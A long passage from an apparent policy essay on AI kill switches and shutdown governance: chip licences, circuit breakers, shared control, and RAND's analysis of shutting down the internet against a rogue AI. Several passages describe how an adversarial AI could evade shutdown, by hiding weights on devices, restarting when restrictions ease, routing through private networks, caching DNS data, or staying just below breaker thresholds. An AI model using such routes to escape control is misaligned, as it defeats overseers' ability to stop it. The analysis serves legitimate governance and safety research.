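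Reber's warning about attackers is still a serious one, for a reason that has little to do with eavesdropping. Suppose that one secret key authorises shutdown commands for a whole generation of chips. If the chance of somebody stealing it is 0.5% a year, the chance over ten years is

$$1-0.995^{10},$$

or about 5%, and the thief could threaten hospitals and banks that run AI as well as AI developers. Splitting the key among several organisations would reduce this risk, but each extra organisation that must approve an order could also delay a genuine shutdown.

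Nvidia had a commercial reason to object. China supplied about 13% of its revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025. A few days before Reber's statement, the Chinese internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Members of Congress were meanwhile proposing that exported chips report their location. Nvidia needed to reassure Chinese customers and discourage American legislators, and Reber's statement served both purposes. This commercial interest does not refute the engineering argument, but it gives Nvidia a reason to oppose even a well-designed control.

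Advocates of chip security reply that a control need not be secret or give anyone access to a customer's data. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 proposal by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers from the Center for a New American Security, suggests building on security features that many chips already have. For example, a chip can check the manufacturer's digital signature before it runs new firmware, its built-in software, so customers already depend on a manufacturer to guard a powerful secret key. A published mechanism that outside experts have tested would also differ from the "secret" backdoor that Reber condemns.

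This reply works best for controls that cannot turn a chip off. If someone breaks a system that only reports locations, smugglers may be able to hide their chips, but the hospital's computers keep working. Nvidia itself announced optional software in December 2025 that lets customers track where their chips are. A chip operating licence is harder to defend this way. An attack, a dispute or a mistake could stop the licensing body from renewing the authorisation, and the customer's machines would then stop working.

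### The internet kill switch of 2010

A government may be able to use a kill switch to silence a law-abiding company even if the switch can't stop a rogue AI. A rogue system can hide or copy itself, but a company has offices, staff and bank accounts, and will usually obey an order. Thierer told Reason that a compulsory switch over any information technology would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He also sees a conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

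Americans had a similar argument in June 2010, when Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which opponents called the "internet kill switch" bill. It would have let the President declare a national cyber emergency when an attack threatened the country's most important infrastructure. A new centre in the Department of Homeland Security could then have ordered the infrastructure's owners to take emergency measures. These had to be the least disruptive feasible, and would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed them.

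The text did not mention turning off the internet, but it gave no closed list of permitted measures, and some of the infrastructure it covered carried internet traffic. About two dozen organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to the sponsors that month to ask for clearer limits because they feared that officials could use an emergency to restrict lawful communication. Reason also mentions the worry that central control would create a single point of failure.

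The sponsors replied that the President already had a cruder power under the Communications Act of 1934, which allows a president to close or take over communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. They presented their bill as a more precise alternative. Lieberman then made that claim harder to believe by telling CNN that the Chinese government could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed to be able to do the same.

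The Senate Homeland Security Committee approved the bill unanimously after adding a rule that an emergency could not last more than 120 days without Congress's consent. The full Senate never voted on it. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests, which gave the critics a vivid example. The three senators condemned the shutdown. In February they introduced a new version that expressly denied any official the authority to shut down the internet, but Congress did not pass that one either.

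The episode is better evidence about politics than about abuse, because nobody ever held the power. H.R. 9917 is narrower than the earlier bill, since an order applies to one company's AI system and not to the networks that everybody uses. But its orders have no expiry date, a safeguard that the earlier bill included and still failed. With a 30-day limit, officials would have to justify continuing a shutdown, and they could renew the order if the danger remained. A company shut down by mistake would not have to rely entirely on a court to restore its service.

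Supporters of the AI bill can also adapt the sponsors' argument about the 1934 Act. The government can act against AI models without a shutdown law, as its use of export law against Anthropic's models showed. Officials who act under a general law may face fewer relevant limits than they would under one that defines an emergency and requires a report to Congress. This is a good argument for a narrow statute, but it would be stronger if the statute prevented officials from using the older laws to get around its limits, which H.R. 9917 does not clearly do.

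### Foreign switches and AI without one

Some people who worry about abuse want to hold a switch themselves. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Mark Boost, the head of the British cloud company Civo, supports giving UK ministers emergency powers over AI and data centres. But he argues that dependence on American technology gives foreign governments and companies "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. ITPro also cites a survey by Proton, a Swiss company that sells private email and storage, in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. Civo and Proton both gain when customers leave American providers, and the survey doesn't measure how likely a cut-off is. Britain does depend on American technology, though, and a British switch would not reduce that dependence.

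Developers of decentralised AI would prefer that nobody had a kill switch. One of the best known, Illia Polosukhin, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. He later co-founded NEAR, a blockchain project, and promotes "user-owned AI", arguing that systems controlled by a few companies will serve those companies' interests. If a provider can withdraw a model, the threat of withdrawal may be enough to make users accept new prices or restrictions, and a government can put pressure on users through the provider. On this view, having no off switch protects users as a constitution protects citizens, by putting some things beyond the power of whoever is in charge.

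Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded from the attack on his company that AI safety would come from open collaboration, "with broad access to AI for every defender". Defenders who run AI tools on their own machines don't lose them when a provider receives a shutdown order. Delangue has a commercial interest in openness, since Hugging Face's business depends on sharing models, but the point applies equally to a hospital's security team.

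The best reply is that if a censor cannot stop a network, its users cannot stop it when it harms them either. In July 2024, thieves stole about $8 million in digital tokens from users of Bittensor, a network that pays independent operators to provide AI services. The foundation behind the network halted transactions on its blockchain. This central switch limited the theft, although the project appealed to people partly because it was not supposed to have one. But the halt affected only the ledger that records payments, and operators who held copies of AI models could have kept running them.

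## The case for many smaller switches

Bittensor's foundation was able to limit a theft because it had kept a switch for one part of the network. People who favour many smaller switches want that arrangement everywhere. They would leave infrastructure decentralised, give whoever runs each part a way to halt it, and prepare everyone else to manage while that part is off.

One advantage of smaller switches is that each mistake would stop fewer services. Suppose a country's AI services all depend on one switch, which has a 1% chance of being used by mistake each year. If a hundred switches replaced it, each covering a hundredth of the services and carrying the same 1% risk, an average of one would be used by mistake each year, so the expected loss would be the same. But if the switches were independent, mistakes would almost never stop everything at once. The country would have frequent small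 outages instead of a rare national one, and hospitals and banks can plan for small outages more easily.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) compares AI incidents to fires and proposes firebreaks at every level of society. Someone who lets an AI agent manage their money could keep a second account that the agent can't reach. A company could cap the number of orders an agent places per hour, so that an agent that tries to order thousands of parts does little damage before somebody notices. A utility could stay able to run its system by hand, and a data-centre operator could build a way to stop one customer's AI without turning off the whole building.

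Most of these controls work even if nobody knows who is responsible for an incident. In July, Hugging Face could disconnect its own machines without waiting to learn that OpenAI's models were responsible.

### Circuit breakers for accidents, escalation for adversaries

Small switches are not enough for some emergencies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, published in May 2026 by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, offers a way to decide when to use something larger. It first separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. No emergency plan helps in the impossible cases, so any useful work on them has to be done beforehand. When control can be regained, the right response depends on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it.

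In an accidental loss of control, for example, many agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people can follow, until they exhaust the supply. Breaking the connection between the agents ends the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers.

Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation against an adversarial system, which tries to undermine human control and adapts to each measure against it. Officials start with limited measures and get approval from a higher level each time they move to a harsher one. They keep each measure in force until they have verified that the system is no longer a threat. The idea comes from Cold War writing on nuclear strategy, though Gruetzemacher uses it mainly to keep the response proportionate.

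He sorts the measures into three classes of severity:

| Class | Circuit breakers for an accident | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, speed limits, points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI against the system |
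| 1: significant limits on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, division of the national network into segments, emergency controls on computing power | Network segmentation or shutdown, denial of computing power, a joint response with other countries |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

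Class 0 includes a developer's own emergency stops and can include closing a single data centre. A Class 2 shutdown, by contrast, could disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people. Under Gruetzemacher's rule, officials should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would do. He lists circuit breakers for Class 2 but considers them a poor fit in most cases, because a false alarm would do so much harm. He makes an exception for incidents that have already damaged people's ability to respond.

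An adversarial system could also return after it has been contained. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of its weights on many people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When governments seem to be relaxing their restrictions, the program restarts the system. This is speculative, but it shows why a quick reset works better for an accident than for an adversary. He suggests that data centres restart in a "safe mode" for checks before they return to normal work.

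The framework's main weakness is that it leaves out detection, so it doesn't explain how officials would tell an accident from an adversary in the first few hours. The Hugging Face breach would have been hard to classify, because the models did real damage while following a test's instructions. A sensible default would be to trip the breaker in either case and require evidence before anyone resets it.

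Gruetzemacher also counts a slow loss of control as accidental, such as when people come to depend on AI over many years and forget how to manage without it. A breaker that trips on sudden changes would miss this.

### Stock-market halts and reactor shutdowns

Gruetzemacher's examples of working circuit breakers include those in stock exchanges and nuclear reactors. US exchanges adopted market-wide breakers in 1988, the year after a crash. Under current rules, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. If the fall reaches 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day.

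The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. In a filing reproduced in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), the New York Stock Exchange agreed with an industry review that the breakers had worked as intended. This was a modest standard, meaning that trading stopped at the right moment and exchanges waited the full 15 minutes before starting to reopen. On 9 March, prices recovered a little after the halt, but the index still closed 7.6% down. On 16 March, it reached the limit one second after the market opened and closed 12% down. The halts gave traders time to think, but four episodes can't show whether prices would have fallen further without them.

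A breaker can also change the behaviour it is meant to control. In 1998 the New York exchange stopped trading for half an hour whenever the Dow Jones average fell 350 points. Regulators then raised the first limit to about 900 points, partly because they feared early halts would cause panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it begins. An AI agent with information about its limits might likewise speed up to finish a task before a breaker trips, or stay just below the threshold.

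The exchanges also have smaller switches than the market-wide halt. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a US government guide for investors, describes a separate mechanism for sudden price moves in a single stock, so trouble with one company doesn't require closing the whole market. The market-wide halt depends on one index, which is a single point of failure, so after March 2020 a task force recommended a backup in case the index became unavailable.

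In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a loss of power lets the rods drop and stop the chain reaction, an emergency shutdown called a scram. Gruetzemacher wants AI breakers to fail safe in the same way, so that damaging a breaker disconnects the AI system. This is harder to arrange when the system runs something essential, because disconnecting it may be dangerous.

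A scram doesn't remove all the danger either. The fuel goes on producing heat, at first about 7% of the reactor's full power, so operators must keep cooling it. At Fukushima in March 2011, the three reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then disabled their cooling, and all three melted down.

Exchanges and reactors also have an advantage over AI because everyone agrees which number to watch, such as a share index or a reactor's temperature, and that number has a clear limit. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Automatic breakers are therefore most promising for things a computer can count, such as an agent's spending, its network traffic or the number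 of copies it has started, rather than for deception, which nobody can measure in the same way.

### Sharing a switch among several holders

Larger switches need human judgement, and one way to make that judgement more reliable is to divide it. Suppose that three people or organisations hold a switch together. Each acts with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the switch works only if at least $k$ of them act. The probability of this is

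$$\sum_{i=k}^{3}\binom{3}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{3-i}.$$

Let $p$ be 0.9 in a real emergency and 0.01 in a false alarm. A single holder would then stop the system in 90% of emergencies and 1% of false alarms. With three holders, the result depends on how many must act:

| Holders who must act | Switch works in a real emergency | Switch misfires in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 3% |
| Any two | 97.2% | 0.03% |
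| All three | 72.9% | One in a million |

Requiring two holders is the only rule here that beats a single holder on both counts. Requiring all three nearly eliminates mistakes, but the switch then fails in more than a quarter of emergencies, because any one holder can block it.

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose there are ten false alarms for every real emergency. Requiring two holders instead of one then prevents about 11 mistaken shutdowns for each additional emergency the holders miss. This is worthwhile if a mistaken shutdown does more than about 9% as much harm as a missed emergency. Requiring the third holder as well is worthwhile only if a mistaken shutdown does more than about 80 times as much harm as a missed emergency. Two out of three therefore looks like a good rule for a large shutdown under a wide range of assumptions.

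All of this depends on the holders being independent. Suppose half of each holder's 1% risk of a mistake comes from something they share, such as an intelligence report that misleads all three. The two-holder rule then misfires in about 0.5% of false alarms instead of 0.03%. The all-three rule also misfires in about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times as often as before, so requiring the third holder's agreement adds almost no protection.

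Shared pressure causes the opposite problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a powerful government persuades all three holders to do nothing in a real emergency, while each still acts 90% of the time overall. Even if any one of them can use the switch alone, it now fails one time in twenty, compared with one in a thousand if they acted independently. Three holders who rely on the same government for money and information may be little better than one.

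### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed shared control over most of the world's AI hardware. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he first recommends making people liable for harm their AI systems cause. He would consider extending this liability to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, to give them a reason to secure it. He would go further only if he became convinced that the world needed something stronger. He would then choose a way to cut available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years, to gain time to prepare if AI close to superintelligence began to act dangerously.

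Manufacturers would put a trusted chip into new industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. Under this form of chip operating licence, the hardware would keep running only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not stop one customer's machines without stopping everyone else's.

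Although the proposal needs all three signatures, it belongs in the "any one" row of the table, because the signatures permit the hardware to continue. Any of the three bodies can stop everything by refusing to sign. That makes the switch easy to use in an emergency, but also easy to set off by accident, and there would be a new chance of an accident every week. If each body had a 1% chance of wrongly failing to sign in a given week, the chance of at least one mistaken stop in a year would be

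$$1-0.99^{156},$$

or about 79%. To bring this down to 1.5%, each body would have to fail no more than once in 10,000 weeks. Alternatively, the hardware could accept any two of the three signatures. The yearly risk would then be about 1.5% even with the original 1% failure rate, although a deliberate stop would need two bodies to refuse.

Buterin regards the all-or-nothing design as a strength. Governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety laws, and he expects exemptions to be much harder to arrange in hardware. The design also partly answers the worry about censorship, because nobody could use the switch against one unpopular company. But although the proposal spreads out control of the switch, using it to stop a single dangerous system would still take the hardware away from every hospital and bank that relied on it.

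The hardware pause would also be slow to take effect. Hardware that had just received its signatures could run for another week, and in that time a system that doubled its copies every day could turn one copy into 128. The delay matters less for a planned pause of a year or more, which is what Buterin has in mind. He describes both liability and the hardware pause as "temporary stopgaps", because he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what requires a supercomputer today.

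### Preparing to live through a shutdown

A switch is of little use if leaders are too afraid of the consequences to use it. Gruetzemacher argues that they will be readier to order a shutdown if they know that society can survive one. The earlier condition $pH>C$ shows why. If $C$ is now the cost of the shutdown to everyone, leaders should order one when the probability $p$ that a system will cause harm $H$ satisfies

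$$p>\frac{C}{H}.$$

If the system could do $1 trillion of damage and a shutdown would cost $500 billion, leaders should act only if they think the damage is more likely than not. If preparation cuts the cost of a shutdown to $50 billion, a 5% chance of that damage is enough. They could then act much earlier, while the evidence is still uncertain and the system has spread less.

Gruetzemacher would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no government has acted on their work. Medical supplies and electricity also need attention. He thinks such preparation is politically easier than slowing AI development, and much of it would also help in other disasters.

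Gruetzemacher also wants preparation that would keep an emergency from becoming uncontrollable. For instance, robots' hardware could require regular authorisation from equipment under human control, and power stations could keep a physical shutdown that no hacker can bypass. He adds that such measures might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because it could be less sure of success. This is the most speculative part of his argument, as it assumes that the system would weigh the risks much as a cautious human planner would.

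Leaders who are readier to act will also act on more false alarms. If they order a shutdown whenever the chance of disaster is above 5%, about 19 out of 20 shutdowns ordered near that threshold will turn out to have been unnecessary. Each one may be worthwhile given what the leaders knew, but the public may not see it that way after ten unnecessary shutdowns. Shared control doesn't solve this, because the holders could all judge the evidence correctly and still order shutdowns that turn out to be unnecessary.

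Jackson argues that companies and countries have a selfish reason to prepare. If a country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $98 billion to accidents, it is only $2 billion better off. A rival with the same gains and 5% lower losses is $6.9 billion better off, and may overtake the first country even if it adopted AI later. The incentive is weaker if accidents spread easily, because a company that pays for its own breakers can still suffer if a neighbour installs none. Jackson calls this a weakest-link problem and suggests that companies coordinate their protection or that governments take the lead.

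### Delays and gaps between countries

Many small switches may respond too slowly when an emergency crosses their boundaries. Firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson warns that their authority is much less clear when officials suspect that a building contains a dangerous AI agent. Even with the authority, officials might not find out in time what to shut off. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND rehearsed this kind of emergency with a simulated committee of the US National Security Council. The participants faced a global cyberattack, and in the second round, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it, according to RAND's full report.

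Delay is a reason to give small and large switches different rules. A mistaken 15-minute halt of one agent costs very little, so any one of several people should be able to order it alone. A national shutdown could cost billions, so at least two holders of that switch should have to agree to it. Local operators could then contain the problems they can see while the holders of the larger switch decide whether to go further.

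Gaps between countries are harder to deal with. If a system is running in ten countries and each has a 90% chance of stopping it, the chance that all ten stop it is only 35%. This may not matter much in an accident, because nine countries could remove most of the activity contributing to the problem. But an adversary that can copy itself needs only one country in which to keep running. Gruetzemacher accepts that no country could manage a major incident of this kind without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty, and he names international coordination as one of the largest gaps in his framework.

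There is also no obvious central alternative. Vermeer examined for RAND what the United States could do alone against a rogue AI anywhere in the world, and found significant limitations and risks in every option. Gruetzemacher proposes that governments negotiate procedures in advance for shutting systems down in several countries at once. Without such procedures, many smaller switches protect well against accidents but much less well against an AI system that is trying to escape.

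## Whether the internet could be shut down to stop an AI

If an AI system had copied itself onto machines in many countries, shutting down the internet might seem to be the only measure that could reach every copy at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what this and other measures would take. Vermeer told the news site Vox that people who discuss catastrophic AI "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

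The paper assumes that a dangerous system has spread around the world or soon will, and that the United States must act alone and at short notice. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so the doubts it raises about a global shutdown don't apply to them.

The purpose of a shutdown would be to stop the system from making more copies and the existing copies from coordinating. Each copy could keep running where it was, so people would still have to find and remove them all, and organise that work without the internet. Meanwhile payments, industrial controls, traffic systems, emergency services and armed forces would lose connections they rely on.

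### Withdrawing the routes

A network can withdraw the routes it has announced through BGP, and other networks then stop sending it traffic for those addresses. The largest networks, called Tier 1 networks, own infrastructure in several countries and can reach the whole internet by exchanging traffic with one another for free. Vermeer estimates that if all of them withdrew their routes at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable.

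They could also block all routes and then ignore withdrawals from neighbouring networks. This would prolong the outage, because traffic would keep flowing towards dead ends. Something similar happened by accident in August 2020, when the American provider CenturyLink kept announcing routes that no longer worked.

For this to stop an AI, the US government would have to take control of nearly all the Tier 1 networks at once, and those networks would have to be able to halt routing quickly. Nobody publishes an official list of these networks, and many are outside the United States. The government could perhaps force the American ones to comply, but that might only isolate the United States from the rest of the world. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large disturbance, and some would probably reverse it automatically.

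The plan also assumes that the AI could not build usable routes through smaller and private networks. Vermeer considers this the least realistic assumption, because a capable system might set up such routes on machines it already controlled. He adds that a complete shutdown would require all roughly 200,000 autonomous systems to withdraw their routes.

That figure is too high. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026), from the organisation that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, counted 78,078 autonomous systems in the global routing table on 28 February. Registries have allocated more numbers than that, but a shutdown would only need to cover the ones in use. The lower count makes little difference to the argument, because no government could get 78,000 operators to act together either.

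The number of networks that carry traffic for others is more useful, since detours would have to run through them. NSRC's *IPv4 R&E Routing Table Report* (2026), which views the same system from Brazil, found 78,040 autonomous systems a week earlier. Of these, 66,756 appeared only at the ends of routes. The other 11,284 carried traffic for other networks, so many networks would remain to build on after the Tier 1 networks were gone.

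### Disabling the domain name system

Every DNS lookup ultimately depends on the root, which directs machines to the servers for endings such as ".org". Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers. Each "server" is an address that many machines share, and nearly 2,000 machines around the world answer queries to the 13 addresses. Vermeer thinks the root may be an easier target than the routes because nine of the twelve operators are headquartered in US territory. The other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The operators could turn the machines off or make them give false answers.

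All twelve root server operators would have to cooperate, because a machine that gets no reply from one root server tries another, and a single operator that refused could keep much of the system working. If the nine American operators were certain to obey and each of the other three independently had an 80% chance of obeying, there would be only about a 50% chance that all twelve would obey. The operators would also have to push the change out quickly to every machine they run.

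Even if all of them did so, lookups would not stop immediately, because other servers store recent answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day, although some network administrators keep copies of the root file that would last longer. In that day, a system that doubled its number of copies daily would double it once more.

The main difficulty is that an AI may not need domain names, because a program can store the numeric addresses of the machines it needs to reach. It could also keep its own copy of the root file, which anyone can download and which takes up only a few megabytes. The millions of people and businesses that had made no such preparation would lose access to websites and services. Disabling the domain name system could therefore do more harm to the people responding to the emergency than to the AI they were trying to stop.

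### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

Physical disconnection would work even against a system that needed neither BGP nor DNS. It would involve cutting connections at the exchange points, where networks meet, and at the places where submarine cables come ashore. More than 1,000 exchange points have at least two networks connected to them, and companies had built or planned over 600 submarine cables by early 2025. The cables reportedly carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents.

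Traffic is far more concentrated than these totals suggest. A few exchange points, including those in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London, São Paulo and Ashburn in Virginia, carry a disproportionate share. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest, together with important groups of cables, would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic and might cut off some regions entirely.

He nonetheless considers complete disconnection physically impossible in the time available. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly every government would have to agree. Large internet companies also connect directly to one another and own private fibre and submarine cables, so much of their traffic never passes through a public exchange. Satellites and the links within each country would remain too. The internet would still work, but much more slowly.

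The effect of slower links on an AI would depend on what it was trying to send. Suppose its weights take up one terabyte. Sending a copy would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. Slower links could therefore do a lot to prevent new copies, but they would do little to prevent coordination, because existing copies could exchange short instructions over almost any connection.

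The paper's two other options don't depend on how the internet is built. Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground, but it might take about 150 of them to cover a tenth of the world's land. Their effects inside buildings are uncertain, and they could provoke nuclear retaliation. Narrower AI programs could compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt down its copies, but nobody knows whether they would succeed or stay under control.

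### Random failures and deliberate attacks

Vermeer argues that a shutdown would fail because the internet is redundant. Physicists have studied the same question using much the same measure as Baran, the size of the largest group of nodes that can still communicate. In *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived how many random failures it takes to break up that group.

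Imagine following a link to a node. One of its links leads back to where you came from, so it needs at least one more if you are to go any further. A large connected group can exist only if the nodes you reach in this way have more than two links on average. This average is higher than the ordinary one, because following links leads more often to nodes that have many of them. If a node has $k$ links and angle brackets mean an average over all nodes, it is

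$$\kappa=\frac{\langle k^2\rangle}{\langle k\rangle}.$$

When a fraction $p$ of the nodes fails at random, the survivors lose links as well, and $\kappa$ falls to $\kappa(1-p)+p$. Setting this equal to two gives the fraction at which the network breaks up:

$$p_c=1-\frac{1}{\kappa-1}.$$

If every node has four links, $\kappa$ is 4 and the network holds together until two-thirds of its nodes have failed. Now suppose 99% of the nodes have three links and the other 1% are hubs with 103 each. The average is still four links per node, but $\kappa$ is 28.75 and the threshold rises to 96%, because random failures leave enough hubs working to connect the remaining nodes.

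Adding hubs has made the network much better at surviving accidents but much more vulnerable to an attacker who knows which nodes are hubs. If the attacker removes that 1% first, the rest of the network breaks up after only a third of its remaining nodes fail.

Cohen and colleagues applied their formula to the internet, where measurements suggested that most nodes had few links and a few had very many. They estimated that $\kappa$ was roughly the cube root of the number of nodes. For a million nodes, $\kappa$ would be about 100, so about 99% of the nodes would have to fail at random before the network collapsed.

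The internet would be less usable after heavy damage than this suggests. Link, LaViolette and colleagues, in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, calculated that if each node of an internet-like network had a 50% chance of failing, only about a quarter of the surviving nodes, or one in eight of the original nodes, would still belong to the main connected group. They also found that this group disappeared once about 90% of nodes had failed. *Network robustness and fragility*, which limits how many links a node can have, finds that the network survives the loss of just over 80% of its nodes. Either loss would be a disaster for ordinary users, but an AI might need only a small connected group of powerful machines.

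A government would choose its targets, so the results for deliberate attacks are more relevant to a kill switch than those for random failures. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási tested a map of 6,209 autonomous systems. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average path between the rest, while removing 2.5% at random did not lengthen it. The map broke into fragments when about the best-connected 3%, fewer than 200 networks, had been removed. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, a follow-up to the work on random failures, supported this result mathematically.

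If the same share still applied, an attacker would need to remove about 2,300 of today's autonomous systems. The real number could be lower at first, because the map treats every link as open to all traffic, whereas a company that buys connections from two large networks doesn't usually carry traffic between them. Removing the few dozen largest networks could cut off many others from each other, even if physical paths between them remained. But operators could change their routing rules within hours if they had a strong enough reason, and so could an AI that controlled some of the networks.

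### Where the hubs are

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) strongly disputed the idea that the internet has a few vulnerable hubs in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*. They argued that the routers with the most links, the machines that pass traffic along, are at the edge of the internet. A router can handle only a limited amount of traffic, so it can have many slow links or a few fast ones. Routers that carry traffic between cities need fast links, so they have few. The routers with many links mostly connect homes and offices, and losing one cuts off only its own users.

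Doyle and colleagues compared two model networks whose routers had the same numbers of links. The best-connected routers formed the centre of the first network but sat at the edge of the second, as in Abilene, a network that connected American universities through routers in 11 cities. The second network carried over 100 times as much traffic as the first. When the researchers removed the most important routers one by one, the first network failed quickly, while the second kept most of its capacity for much longer. Even after substantial damage, the second carried more traffic than the first had carried intact.

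The disagreement is partly about what counts as a node. Albert and colleagues removed autonomous systems, each of which may contain thousands of routers in many cities. A government can remove such a node by ordering the company that runs it to withdraw its routes. Cutting cables or blowing up a building disables only the equipment there, and the company can usually reroute its traffic. The hub theory is therefore a better guide to a shutdown by legal order than to a physical attack, where the objection to it is strongest.

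Doyle and colleagues also identified a different weakness in the internet's protocols, which can route around parts that go silent but cope much less well with a part that stays on and sends false information. CenturyLink's outage was of this second kind, since its customers could have switched to other providers more easily if its network had gone completely offline. This suggests that an effective internet kill switch would work by corrupting the system's information instead of removing equipment, and would therefore be hard to control.

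### New keys that could become switches

Engineers have tried to prevent false information by adding digital signatures to internet routing and naming. In routing, five regional registries issue certificates that let a network prove which addresses it may announce. Under the BGPsec standard, each network also signs a route before passing it on. DNSSEC protects names in a similar way, using a chain of signatures that begins at a single root key. These systems make it harder for an impostor to redirect traffic, but they give whoever holds the keys near the top some power over everyone below.

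*Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues, 2017) describes how a hostile government could use those keys to disconnect another country. It could force or trick a registry into revoking the certificate of a large internet provider. Networks that used BGPsec would then reject the provider's routes and those of every network whose certificate depended on it. It could also steal a provider's key, forge routes that appeared to pass through that provider, and discard the traffic that followed them. Some registries hold their customers' keys, so a break-in at one of them could affect many networks.

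The equivalent attack on DNSSEC would use a stolen key for a domain ending such as Canada's ".ca". The thief could alter the records used to verify names under that ending, and any machine that checked signatures strictly would treat those names as invalid. The root key would give control over every ending at once, so its guardians keep it in tamper-resistant hardware at several sites. If all that hardware became inaccessible, five out of seven trusted people would have to bring their shares of a backup key.

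Such a switch would be slow to undo. The root's operators plan to publish a replacement for a stolen key within 48 hours, but machines that do not update automatically would stay broken until someone repaired them. Rothenberger and colleagues expected recovery from a stolen routing key to take up to two days. Recovery from an attack on both the naming and routing systems could take longer, because engineers might need each one working to repair the other.

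These delays would help somebody trying to stop an AI, but the switch would be weaker in practice than in the analysis. Rothenberger and colleagues assumed that every network used the new protocols and that nobody could return to the old ones. Networks have been slow to adopt them. According to APNIC, signed authorisations covered about 60% of announced address blocks in February 2026, but they affect only networks that check them. An operator facing a deliberate shutdown could also turn the checks off. An AI that ran its own name lookups could likewise skip verification, which is optional for the machine that receives an answer.

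Rothenberger and colleagues concluded that designers of security systems should decentralise them so that nobody can use them to disconnect a country. A global off switch for AI would require designers to do the opposite, and its advocates would have to persuade every country to trust whoever controlled it.

The same paper proposes two measures for comparing shutdowns. Effectiveness is the damage done to the target as a share of the greatest damage possible. Precision is the damage done to the target as a share of all the damage done. If an AI's communications make up 0.1% of internet traffic, a shutdown that blocks 90% of all traffic is 90% effective but only 0.1% precise. Better engineering could increase effectiveness without improving precision, because the networks cannot reliably distinguish the AI's traffic from anyone else's.

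### What national shutdowns show

Governments have shut down the internet within their own borders many times. In the best-known example, Egypt's main internet providers withdrew about 3,500 routes within half an hour, shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011. The government needed only four or five large companies to comply, and it could threaten their licences and staff.

The shutdown still had gaps. Noor Group, a smaller provider whose customers included the Egyptian stock exchange, stayed online for another three days. The submarine cables that cross Egypt kept carrying traffic between Europe and Asia. Some Egyptians dialled foreign internet providers over landlines. The government restored most connections on 2 February, after about five days.

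The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost of Egypt's shutdown at $90 million, or $18 million a day. This covered only lost revenue from telephone and internet services, which it put at 3% to 4% of Egypt's economic output. The same share of the world economy would be roughly $10 billion a day. A global shutdown would cost much more than that, because the estimate leaves out losses to businesses that can't operate without a connection, and far more businesses depend on one today.

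Egypt's internet connections still run through only a few places. *BGP in 2025* (Huston, 2026), a review of the year's routing data, notes a fire on 7 July 2025 at Cairo's Ramses Central building, a critical telecommunications hub. If an accident in one building can disrupt a country's connections, its government can disconnect the country with a few phone calls.

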